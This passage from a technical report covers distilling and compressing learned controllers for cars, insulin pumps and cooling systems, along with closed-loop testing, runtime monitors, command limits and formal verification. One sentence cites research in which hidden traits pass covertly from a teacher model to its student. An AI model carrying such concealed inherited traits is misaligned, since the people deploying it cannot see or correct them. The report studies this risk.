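where *u*ₛ and *u*ₜ are the two commands for input *x*. One wild steering command barely changes an agreement rate, but it sets the value of *D*. Testing finds only the largest deviation among the inputs tried, so the true maximum may be higher. A proof over the whole input region can give a real upper limit if the models are small enough.

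A small deviation can be more dangerous than a large one. If a lane-keeping car is travelling at 30 m/s with 2.7 m between its axles, and the student steers 1° wrong for a single 50 ms cycle, the car turns by about half a degree and the next few commands correct it. Suppose a second student always steers 0.4° too far to the left, and its teacher steers back by 0.5° for every metre the car is off centre. The car drifts left until the correction cancels the error, at 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 m from the centre. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this one ends up driving 5 cm from the line. With a tolerance of half a degree, the second student would still have an agreement rate of 100%.

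Only a closed-loop test would show where the car ends up when the student drives. The developer starts the student and the teacher from the same positions, lets each drive, and compares collisions, distance from the lane centre or whatever else matters. The results reflect how the student's errors build up and how well it recovers from them. The test also doesn't penalise a student for differing from its teacher when the difference is harmless or an improvement.

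Closed-loop tests are slower, and they need either a good simulator or a real machine that can fail safely. Average outcomes can hide rare disasters, as average agreement rates can. If a backstop is active during the test, the result measures the student and the backstop together, so the developer should record how often the backstop intervenes and compare that with the rate for the teacher. If it intervenes ten times as often for the student, the student has lost some of the teacher's ability, even if neither ever crashes.

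### A neural network that copied an insulin controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a small learned controller against the controller it copied, in people with type 1 diabetes rather than in a simulator. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose of insulin and delivers it through a pump. Too little insulin does damage over years, and too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. The usual target is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and trials report the percentage of time glucose stays in that range.

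*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sensor reading lags behind blood glucose, and that rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. A bad dose may therefore cause harm long after the controller gave it.

The teacher was a model-predictive controller, which uses equations to forecast glucose and picks the dose that should keep it closest to the target over the forecast period. Biotech Hunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the equations as a model of human metabolism in diabetes. Because the teacher was a conventional controller built for one job, the experiment can't show what a student would lose if its teacher were a general AI model, such as a vision-language model.

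The first trial took place in 2023. According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults stayed at a hotel, kept to their daily routines as far as possible, and used each controller for 20 hours. (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists a planned 18 hours.) Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the original controller. Time below 70 mg/dL was about 2% with both. The network needed one sixth of the computation, which would help the researchers run the algorithm inside the pump, as they want to do.

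The difference of 1.4 percentage points comes to about 17 minutes in 20 hours. For comparison, Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe another crossover study, in which each participant used both a model-predictive controller and a simpler one that reacts to the current glucose error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Time in range was 74.4% with the predictive controller and 63.7% with the simpler one. The two studies' conditions differed, but the network was much closer to its teacher than those two conventional controllers were to each other.

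### A network of 11 kilobytes

The Virginia group then made a smaller network for a system called AIDANET. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that it takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Because it is roughly 300 times smaller, the controller could run on the modest chips in existing pumps.

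Rodrigues and colleagues also describe a direct comparison of doses, made afterwards on recorded data. In 99% of cases, the small network's dose was within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. The doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

These are good results, but neither figure is the largest deviation. A 99% limit doesn't restrict the size of the other 1%. A controller that gives a dose every five minutes, as many do, gives 288 a day, and about three of those may differ by more than the stated amount. Even one extra dose of 5 units could be dangerous, though three of 0.04 units would hardly matter.

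Small differences could also add up, like the constant steering error. If every dose were too high by the full 31.7 thousandths of a unit, the extra insulin would come to 0.76 units over two hours. That would eventually lower glucose by 38 mg/dL in an adult whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, which is fairly typical. In practice the errors probably point in both directions and largely cancel, and the controller would reduce later doses as glucose fell. But it can't remove insulin that is already under the skin. Publishing the average error with its sign, along with the 99% limit, would show whether the network has such a bias.

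The perfect match below 70 mg/dL offers limited reassurance, because almost any sensible controller stops giving insulin at that level. Insulin takes an hour or more to reach its peak effect, so the dose that causes a low usually comes earlier, when glucose is still in the normal range and perhaps already falling. A more demanding test would compare the doses given in the two hours before each low.

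### What the pilot compared

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports the trial of the 11-kilobyte network. Six adults spent seven days on their usual care and seven days on AIDANET in everyday conditions. Their usual care was a commercial automated system that relies on the user to enter meals. AIDANET can work without meal entries, but the participants also tried two ways of announcing meals, for one day each.

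| Measure | Usual care | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 168.0 | 161.3 |
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The table compares AIDANET with the care these people already had. It doesn't measure what the network lost by being made smaller, since nobody in the trial used the larger version. Measuring that loss requires giving the larger version to the other arm, as the 2023 hotel trial did. A larger AIDANET study, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, enrolled 34 adults and adolescents at three sites, but it also compared AIDANET with usual care.

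With six people, even the comparison with usual care is very uncertain. The average gain in time in range was 3.1 points. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would be about −7 to +14 points, so AIDANET could be clearly worse or much better. The averages were also unsteady across the two meal options. Time in range was 57.1% on the day participants counted carbohydrates and 70.5% on the day they used a simpler "easy bolus" button. Rodrigues and colleagues note that cautious insulin settings and uncontrolled differences in diet may have affected these results.

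In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new controller may be, then test whether they can rule out a larger loss. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that two controllers are equally good, because a tiny trial will miss most differences. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a non-inferiority trial from Chinese hospitals that compared senior specialists with a machine-learning system for managing type 2 diabetes over five days. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the specialists, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 points. A loss of up to 2.7 points therefore remains plausible, and a developer replacing a teacher needs to know the equivalent figure for the small model.

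Doctors in that trial accepted 98.9% of the system's recommendations. This is also an agreement rate, and it doesn't show whether the rejected 1.1% were trivial adjustments or dangerous doses.

### Safety limits around the dosing algorithm

An artificial pancreas doesn't have to rely entirely on its dosing algorithm for safety. In one established design, the software has three layers. One communicates with the sensor and the pump, another decides how much insulin would be best, and a third works to prevent low glucose. Because the safety layer is separate, a developer can introduce it first and seek approval for the more ambitious parts later. The developer can also replace the dosing algorithm with a neural network without rebuilding the safety layer.

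The safety layer makes the system safer, but it also makes the two controllers harder to compare. Suppose the original controller recommends a dangerous dose once a month, its student does so once a day, and the safety layer blocks them all. Patients' glucose would look much the same with either controller. But the student would depend far more on the safety layer, so a fault in that layer would be far more likely to hurt someone. A fair comparison therefore includes the doses each controller requested as well as the doses the pump delivered.

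Human supervision provided further protection in these studies. The 2023 trial took place in a hotel. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, the later pilot started with about 36 hours in a hotel, after which the participants went home and staff monitored them remotely. These precautions were sensible for a first test, but the results therefore don't show how the network would perform over years without supervision, or during an illness, a sensor fault or unusually hard exercise.

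### Losses in rare cases

A small network has fewer weights to store what it learns. Training rewards it for low average error, so we would expect it to use those weights on common inputs and do worse on unusual ones. Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), using image-recognition networks shrunk by pruning or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

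Any two networks disagree on some images because training is partly random. To separate this from the effect of compression, Hooker and colleagues trained groups of 30 networks and picked out the images for which the compressed group's most common answer differed from the full-size group's. Overall accuracy had changed little, but the losses fell heavily on a small set of images. Many of these were unusual examples of their category or poor-quality images that people also found hard to classify.

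This pattern should worry the developer of a controller, because accidents often involve unusual inputs. The study has limits as evidence about distillation, because Hooker and colleagues compressed existing types of network rather than training a new student on a teacher's outputs. Misclassifying one photograph also has no effect on the next, unlike an error in control. Some of the affected images had doubtful labels, so a changed answer wasn't always a loss.

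*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students' predictions often differed from their teachers' on a surprising number of inputs, even when the student was the same size as the teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. The main reason was that training failed to find the weights that would reproduce the teacher. Distillation often made students more accurate without making them faithful copies, and a closer match didn't always improve accuracy.

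The developer of a controller therefore can't assume that evidence about the teacher applies to the student. Ten years of safe operation by the teacher would be little evidence that the student is safe on an input where it acts differently. Stanton and colleagues got a near-perfect match when the student started from weights close to the teacher's. But in experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a shared starting point also allowed hidden traits to pass from teacher to student, so a developer may have to choose between a more faithful copy and one less likely to inherit such traits.

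Later work found the same gap between accuracy and agreement in language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues compared models before and after compression and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of flip partly cancel out in the accuracy score. A model that loses 50 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 50 others has the same accuracy as before but behaves differently on a tenth of the questions. If those questions were traffic situations, the developer would have to examine 50 new failures that the benchmark score did not show.

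Recent results from robotics and driving are more encouraging, partly because developers now train with the important cases in mind. *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. The method identifies the moments that matter most to the task, such as those when a small error would spoil it, and gives them extra emphasis in training, much as VIPER does with states where mistakes matter most. With weights stored in four bits each, a robot-arm model ran up to 2.5 times faster on a small graphics processor and performed nearly as well as before. But it kept all its original weights, at lower precision, and was still far larger than the controllers that engineers can analyse completely.

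*Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Hegde, Yasarla and colleagues, comes closer to replacing a general model. They trained a driving planner together with a multimodal language model, after which the planner could run in the car without it. The error in the planned path was 37% lower overall, and 44% lower in rare situations, than for the same kind of planner without this training. So a small model can learn something useful about unusual cases from a large one.

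However, these figures don't show how much of the large model's ability the small planner failed to learn, because they compare it with a weaker small planner. The path errors also come from recorded drives. The test software compares the planner's proposed path with the one the human driver took, and the next image comes from the recording regardless of what the planner proposed. A planner could therefore have low path errors in this test and still drift out of its lane when it controls the car.

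### How many tests are enough

Suppose a student completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true probability of failing in one trial. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

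*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that the small model fails less than once in a million trials, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure.

None of the six participants in the insulin pilot had a serious adverse event. The rule's approximation isn't accurate for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the chance that a user has a serious event during a week on the system. Other knowledge about insulin pumps makes a risk near that limit very unlikely, but the trial alone can't rule it out. Showing that fewer than one user-week in a million ends in such an event would take three million user-weeks, or about 57,500 years of use.

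Driving needs a similar number of trials. If a trial is one minute of motorway driving at 108 km/h, three million trials amount to 50,000 hours and 5.4 million km. A thousand simulators running in real time could run them in about two days. Simulation saves time, but the result applies only to the simulated road, and more runs don't correct a mistake in the simulator. For the aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which no test programme can provide. Developers who need such low failure rates have to combine testing with proof, independent backup parts and evidence from long service.

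Passing the test is also harder than meeting the target. A student whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim, and with two failures about 6.3 million. These figures assume that the student stays the same. If the developer retrains it to remove the failure, the old trials were not run on the new model, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

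It is easy to overcount independent trials. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 in an hour, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so an hour of driving provides far fewer than 72,000 independent trials. A thousand simulated runs that differ only in the colour of the cars may amount to little more than one. The trials also have to reflect the conditions of actual use, so three million minutes in dry weather can't support a claim about performance in snow.

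Testing rare situations separately can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a stationary fire engine appears in one of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and the developer will accept one crash from this cause in a million minutes. The student may then fail in at most 1 of every 100 encounters. By the rule of three, 300 varied encounters without a crash are enough to support the claim that it meets this limit. Ordinary driving would take about three million minutes to produce that many encounters.

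The saving depends on knowing how common the situation is. If fire engines block the lane five times as often as the developer believed, the crash rate could be five times as high. The 300 encounters cover only fire engines, so the developer needs a separate set of tests for every other known hazard.

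## Limiting what the model may see and do

Test results apply only to the conditions tested, so a developer who has tested a small model on dry motorways by day has good reason to keep it off icy roads at night. The developer writes down the range of conditions in which the model may act, called the input region, and adds software that checks every input against it while the machine runs. The developer also decides what the machine will do when an input falls outside the region, and limits the model's outputs in case it gives a bad command within the region.

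### Writing down the input region

For a lane-keeping controller that receives only a few numbers, a short list of inequalities can define the region: a speed between 10 and 30 m/s, a distance from the lane centre of at most 1 m, a heading error of at most 5°, and a bend radius of at least 500 m. These limits should match the conditions that training, testing and any proof covered.

Weather, place and time of day belong in the region too, but they are harder to define in a camera image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers often choose a learned model because they can't fully specify the task. A developer can write "visibility above 200 m" but can't list every pattern of pixels that counts as a clear road. For an aircraft camera that looks for a runway, the developer can partly solve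 this by calculating, from the aircraft's permitted positions, where the runway can appear in the image and what shape it will have. Software can check both properties, but these checks don't cover glare or a vehicle parked on the runway.

### Checks on sensor readings

A range check compares each reading with its allowed limits. A rate check rejects changes the machine could not physically make, such as a car's speed jumping from 20 to 30 m/s within 50 ms. A consistency check compares readings that should agree, such as speed measured at the wheels and speed measured by satellite positioning.

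*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes running a learned controller on two large cooling systems, where most of the faults these checks look for occurred. Some readings were missing, physically impossible or stuck at one value, and some sensors used different units from the limits. Sensors also drifted. When only one chiller (a machine that cools water) is running, the temperature at its outlet should match the temperature in the pipe it feeds, but in one case the two sensors differed by 2°F. Automatic checks caught many of the data faults, but the engineers found others only by watching the controller closely, or after the building's own control system had disconnected it.

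Checks on a few numbers can be complete, because a few lines of code can determine whether any possible combination of readings satisfies the inequalities. But they cover only the readings, which may be wrong or omit a hazard. A faulty sensor that shows 20 m/s when the car is travelling at 35 m/s will pass a range check, and a fallen tree changes none of the four numbers in the lane-keeping example.

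### Detecting unfamiliar images

Nobody can write a similar list of inequalities that separates ordinary road images from strange ones, so developers build a detector that scores how much each input differs from the training data. They set a threshold score above which the machine treats the input as unfamiliar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors, including these four.

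| Detector | What raises the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Values far from the training average, relative to their normal spread | Assumes the training data form a roughly oval cloud |
| Autoencoder | A network trained to compress and rebuild normal inputs rebuilds this one badly | Can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks trained on different samples predict different things | The disagreement is not a probability |
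| Cumulative sum | Small deviations that persist and add up | Can miss brief anomalies |

All of these methods learn what is normal from a finite set of examples, so none is guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar input. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to whether the model will fail. As Dario and colleagues explain, a model may correctly handle an input unlike anything in its training data and fail on one that closely resembles that data. Some monitors therefore look for signs of failure in the model's behaviour, such as a detected object that vanishes from one image to the next or keeps changing its label. These monitors check for failure more directly, but they can miss errors that are consistent and plausible.

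Mittag and colleagues tested their detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing with nine kinds of injected fault. Several detectors were good at spotting corrupted sensor readings and sudden changes of operating regime. They did much worse when readings arrived late or when the craft began to respond differently to its controls. Late readings are hard to catch because each one looks normal. A car camera with a half-second delay would show an ordinary road, but at 30 m/s the car would be 15 m ahead of where the picture was taken. A simple time check can catch this fault if each image carries a reliable time stamp. The landing task involves only a few numbers, so good results there don't show that the same detectors would work on camera images.

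### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm rate that sounds low can be intolerable in a control loop. A detector that wrongly rejects one normal input in 10,000, in a car that makes 10 decisions a second, produces

36,000 decisions per hour × 1/10,000 = 3.6 false alarms per hour

To get down to one false alarm in 1,000 hours, it could be wrong only once in 36 million decisions.

The developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will miss more unfamiliar inputs. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical detector. Its scores for normal inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve shifted to an average of 4.

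| Threshold | Normal inputs rejected | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 360 | 5% |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 18% |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 39% |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.036 | 77% |

No threshold for this detector gives both a tolerable number of interruptions and a low share of misses, even though the detector is good by ordinary standards, with very little overlap between the two sets of scores.

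If the car reacts only after three consecutive alarms at the lowest threshold, and errors on successive images are independent, false alarms fall to about 0.036 an hour, while the detector still catches most unfamiliar situations that last a second or more. In practice the reduction in false alarms is smaller, because a reflection that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next two. Waiting also delays the reaction by at least 0.2 s, in which time a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m.

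The cumulative sum applies the same idea more gradually. At each step *t*, the monitor updates a running total

*gₜ* = max(0, *gₜ*₋₁ + *eₜ* − *v* − *k*)

where *eₜ* is the current error, *v* its normal average and *k* a small allowance. Suppose a car predicts where nearby vehicles will be, normally with an error of 0.3 m, and the allowance is 0.2 m. A single error of 1.5 m adds 1.0 to the total, which then drains away by 0.2 per step. If the error rises to 1.0 m and stays there, the total grows by 0.5 per step and reaches an alarm level of 2 after four steps. Doubling the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but also doubles the delay, from 0.4 to 0.8 s.

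Two recent driving monitors use prediction errors in this way. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) allows for normal errors that switch between two patterns, so the switch doesn't trigger an alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) lets the developer set the tolerable false alarm rate, but a lower rate means the monitor takes longer to detect a real change. Both methods also have to wait until the other vehicles have moved before they can compare the predictions with what happened.

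The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response. If a sensor misses one reading, the controller can briefly reuse the previous one. If visibility drops, the car can slow down until it is back within its tested conditions. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, drivers would hardly notice slight reductions in speed, but emergency stops on a motorway would kill people. A developer can therefore use a low threshold for mild responses and require stronger evidence before stopping the car or switching to a backup controller.

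### Limits on commands

Input checks can't stop a model from giving a bad command in familiar conditions, so developers limit the commands as well. A hard clamp cuts a command off at its limit. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps, such as tanh(*u*), which approach the limits gradually. A smooth clamp helps during training because small changes in the network always change the output, but it also alters permitted commands. With limits of −1 and 1, tanh changes a command of 0.5 to 0.46 and a command of 1 to 0.76.

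A rate limit restricts how far a command can move in one cycle:

*uₜ* = max(*uₜ*₋₁ − *r*, min(*uₜ*₋₁ + *r*, *u*ᵣₑ𝓆))

where *u*ᵣₑ𝓆 is the requested command and *r* the largest permitted change. Openpilot's panda board limits steering torque in a similar way. With *r* = 0.2° per 50 ms cycle, a single wild request for 10° of steering moves the wheels only 0.2°, but a request that persists will reach 10° after 2.5 s. The limit also slows a justified swerve. Reaching 3° takes 0.75 s, and at 30 m/s the car covers 22.5 m in that time.

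Clamping each command separately fails when the danger comes from their combination. Suppose a car's tyres can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in total, and the model outputs commands for 6 m/s² of braking and 8 m/s² of cornering. Each command is within the limit, but together they need 10 m/s². Projection replaces them with the nearest permitted combination, in this case 4.8 m/s² of braking and 6.4 m/s² of cornering. If *P*(*x*) is the set of combinations permitted in state *x*, and *u*ᵣₑ𝓆 is the model's output, projection chooses the *u* in *P*(*x*) that minimises ‖*u* − *u*ᵣₑ𝓆‖. It leaves a permitted combination unchanged.

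*P*(*x*) is difficult to work out. A car travelling at speed *v* with a maximum deceleration of *b* needs *v*²/2*b* to stop, which is 75 m at 30 m/s and 6 m/s². To avoid hitting a stationary lorry, it has to stay in states where the lorry is at least that far away. *P*(*x*) then contains only the commands that keep the car in those states. Engineers call such a set of states control invariant, which means that from every state in the set, at least one available command keeps the machine inside it. The set depends on *b*, so one worked out for dry tarmac includes states from which the car can't stop in time on ice.

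### ShardNet

If a developer adds projection only after training, the network may keep producing commands that the projection has to change. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) makes projection the network's last layer, so the network trains with it and no setting of the weights can produce a forbidden command.

Earlier networks of this kind needed a convex permitted set, which means that a straight line between any two permitted commands contains only permitted commands. Many real sets aren't convex. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right can't take the average of the two. ShardNet handles a permitted set made up of several convex pieces:

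1. An ordinary network proposes a command.
2. If the command is already in one of the pieces, ShardNet leaves it alone.
3. Otherwise, a second network estimates the distance to each piece, ignoring any that are empty in the current state.
4. ShardNet projects the command onto the piece with the shortest estimated distance.

If the second network estimates badly, the command may move further than necessary, but it still ends up in a permitted piece.

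All the tests used a double integrator, a point that moves along a line while the controller sets its acceleration. Its state is two numbers, position and speed. In one test, the network had to imitate a simple control rule without leaving a region made of two polygons. Ordinary training copied the rule almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but the point often left the region. A method that repaired the trained network until it was safe raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and had a loss of 0.3. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the rule itself sometimes breaks the limits.

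In a harder test, another neural network defined the permitted states, and converting it produced between 5,325 and 13,251 convex pieces. Chung and Kousik ran 3,000 starting points for ten time steps each. When they had first proved the defining network correct, every run stayed safe. Without that proof, 20 of the 3,000 runs (0.667%) broke the safety limits, and in another 5 (0.167%) ShardNet found no permitted command. Projection moves bad commands exactly to the edge of the permitted set, where errors in the defining network are most likely to matter. Chung and Kousik suggest leaving a small margin inside the edge, which gives up some permitted commands.

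These results are for the simplest moving system that control engineers use as an example. Some methods for verifying the defining network become much slower as the number of state variables grows, and solving the projection problem limits how fast ShardNet can respond. ShardNet also needs a backup for states in which no permitted command exists.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has narrowed the limits on a learned controller in a much larger system. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the company let neural networks run the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the software collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient action that met the safety limits.

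The software discarded any action whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. It checked the remaining actions against limits that the data centre's operators had written, and the local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the system broke a limit, it switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

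Energy savings were about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with the period before the AI took control. Gamble and Gao say Google kept the system within "a narrower operating regime to prioritise safety and reliability" and accepted smaller savings. Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), an earlier version that only advised human operators had saved around 40%.

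The gap between 40% and 30% doesn't show how much the narrower limits reduced performance, because the two figures may come from different sites and periods. Both figures come from Google, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The model was restricted but not frozen, since it kept learning from new data.

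Luo and colleagues later adapted the method to a university campus and a commercial complex, where it saved 9% and 13% compared with conventional rules. Their controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The software could guarantee that it met the action limits by never proposing a forbidden action. For the sensor limits, it had to rely on predictions from ten neural networks, and it allowed an action only if their average prediction plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. With an upper limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F but not if it is 1.5°F.

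Nobody had needed to write the limits down so precisely before, and several turned out to be too tight. Sometimes they left the learned controller no permitted action, so control returned to the building's ordinary rules. The engineers also found that those rules produced efficient actions that the learned controller wasn't allowed to take, so they relaxed some limits.

A limit on a sensor reading is reliable only if the sensor is accurate. In one case, the shared supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, and the controller learned to set a chiller to 47°F because the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor. This saved energy, but if the supply sensor was the one in error, the water would have been too warm even though every reading stayed within its limit.

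A trial at a data centre in China gives a better estimate of how much restriction reduces energy savings. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers were allowed to control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a server room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. The table shows how much lower the ratio of cooling energy to server energy was than under conventional control.

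| Units under learned control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

Limiting the controller to four units therefore led to a loss of roughly 3 to 6 percentage points. The tests took place in different months, but a separate series that varied the number of units from one to all showed the same trend. The team saw no violation of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation. If the hours can be treated as independent, the rule of three supports a rate below about one violation in 700 hours.

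There is still little evidence from routine operation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this kind of learned control as being at an early stage in production-scale data centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports one result that supports explicit limits. A controller that first imitated existing control and then had its unsafe actions corrected caused far fewer temperature violations than one that was only penalised for them in training. The imitation may explain part of that improvement.

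### What happens at the boundary

Critics of restriction argue that the model handles easy conditions but stops at the edge of its input region, where conditions become hard, so a person or another system has to take over at the worst moment, possibly with little notice. For example, a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may not be watching the road.

In the F-16 rescue, warnings failed because the pilot was unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and that the pilot could not respond to a cockpit voice or to his instructor's three radio calls. This supports letting a machine take over when seconds matter, provided that a simple controller can then reach a safe state. Levelling the wings and climbing is usually enough for a jet near the ground, but no equally simple manoeuvre works for a car on every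 motorway.

Developers can also set the boundary well before the model starts to fail. Ten seconds' notice at 30 m/s requires a margin of 300 m. Fog, nightfall and the end of a mapped road usually come with some warning, but a load falling from a lorry does not. Handover was much easier for the cooling systems, because they made decisions every five minutes and the conventional rules that took over had run the plant before.

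Without the boundary, the model has to handle conditions it wasn't tested in. This may still be safer than a handover if the model copes well with unfamiliar situations or if most handovers are unnecessary. Suppose a car leaves its tested conditions once in 100 hours, and the model then crashes one time in five. Without a detector, that is one crash in 500 hours. Suppose a detector misses 39% of these cases and raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, each of which hands control to the driver. If one handover in 10,000 ends in a crash, the total falls to about one crash in 880 hours. If one in 1,000 does, the false alarms alone cause about one crash in 280 hours, and the car would be safer without the detector.

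## Proving how the small model behaves: aircraft collision avoidance

A small model can stay inside its input region, obey every limit on its commands and still turn the machine the wrong way. Formal verification can rule out such mistakes if the network is small enough and someone can define a mistake exactly. Researchers have worked on this problem for years with ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft gets too close. Its original design looks up each decision in a very large table, which small neural networks can replace.

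### Bounds for a network with two neurons

The simplest kind of proof follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For example, a tiny steering network for the lane-keeping car has one input, *x*, the car's distance from the lane centre in metres (positive to the left), and one output, *u*, a steering angle in degrees to the right. Its two neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

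*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 1)

*u* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

This network steers 1° for every metre of offset, up to a maximum of 1° either way. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never steers more than 1.5° for any *x* from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. *x* + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 3.
2. *x* − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1.
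3. *u* therefore lies between 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5°. The upper bound of 2 combines *h*₁ = 3 with *h*₂ = 0. No single input produces both, because *h*₁ is 3 only at *x* = 2 and *h*₂ is 0 only when *x* is 1 or less. In a deep network, the loose bounds from one layer go into the next, so the error usually grows.

Cutting the input range into pieces and repeating the calculation for each piece tightens the result.

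| Pieces | Width of each piece | Calculated range of *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | −2° to 2° |
| 4 | 1 m | −1° to 2° |
| 8 | 0.5 m | −1° to 1.5° |
| 40 | 0.1 m | −1° to 1.1° |

Eight pieces are enough for the proof. But a network with five inputs, each cut into eight, needs 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes.

Another way to tighten the bounds is to keep *x* in the formulas for as long as possible. Over the whole range, the line 0.75(*x* + 2) is never below *h*₁, and the line *α*(*x* − 1) is never above *h*₂ for any slope *α* between 0 and 1. Substituting both gives

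*u* ≤ 0.75(*x* + 2) − *α*(*x* − 1) − 1

With *α* = 0.75, the *x* terms cancel and the upper bound is 1.25. The lower bound is −1.25 by symmetry, so this method proves the limit without splitting. It needs only slightly more arithmetic than the interval method, and many modern proof tools use some version of it.

### Reluplex

An exact method gives the true range. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero, so the two neurons in the example have four combinations. With both neurons inactive, *u* = −1. With only *h*₁ active, *u* = *x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1. With both active, *u* = 1. The remaining combination is impossible because *x* would have to be both below −1 and above 1. The true range is therefore −1 to 1.

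This approach quickly becomes impractical, because *n* neurons have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of them. An engineer uses it to search for an input that breaks the property, such as an *x* between −2 and 2 for which *u* is at least 1.5. If no such input exists, the property holds.

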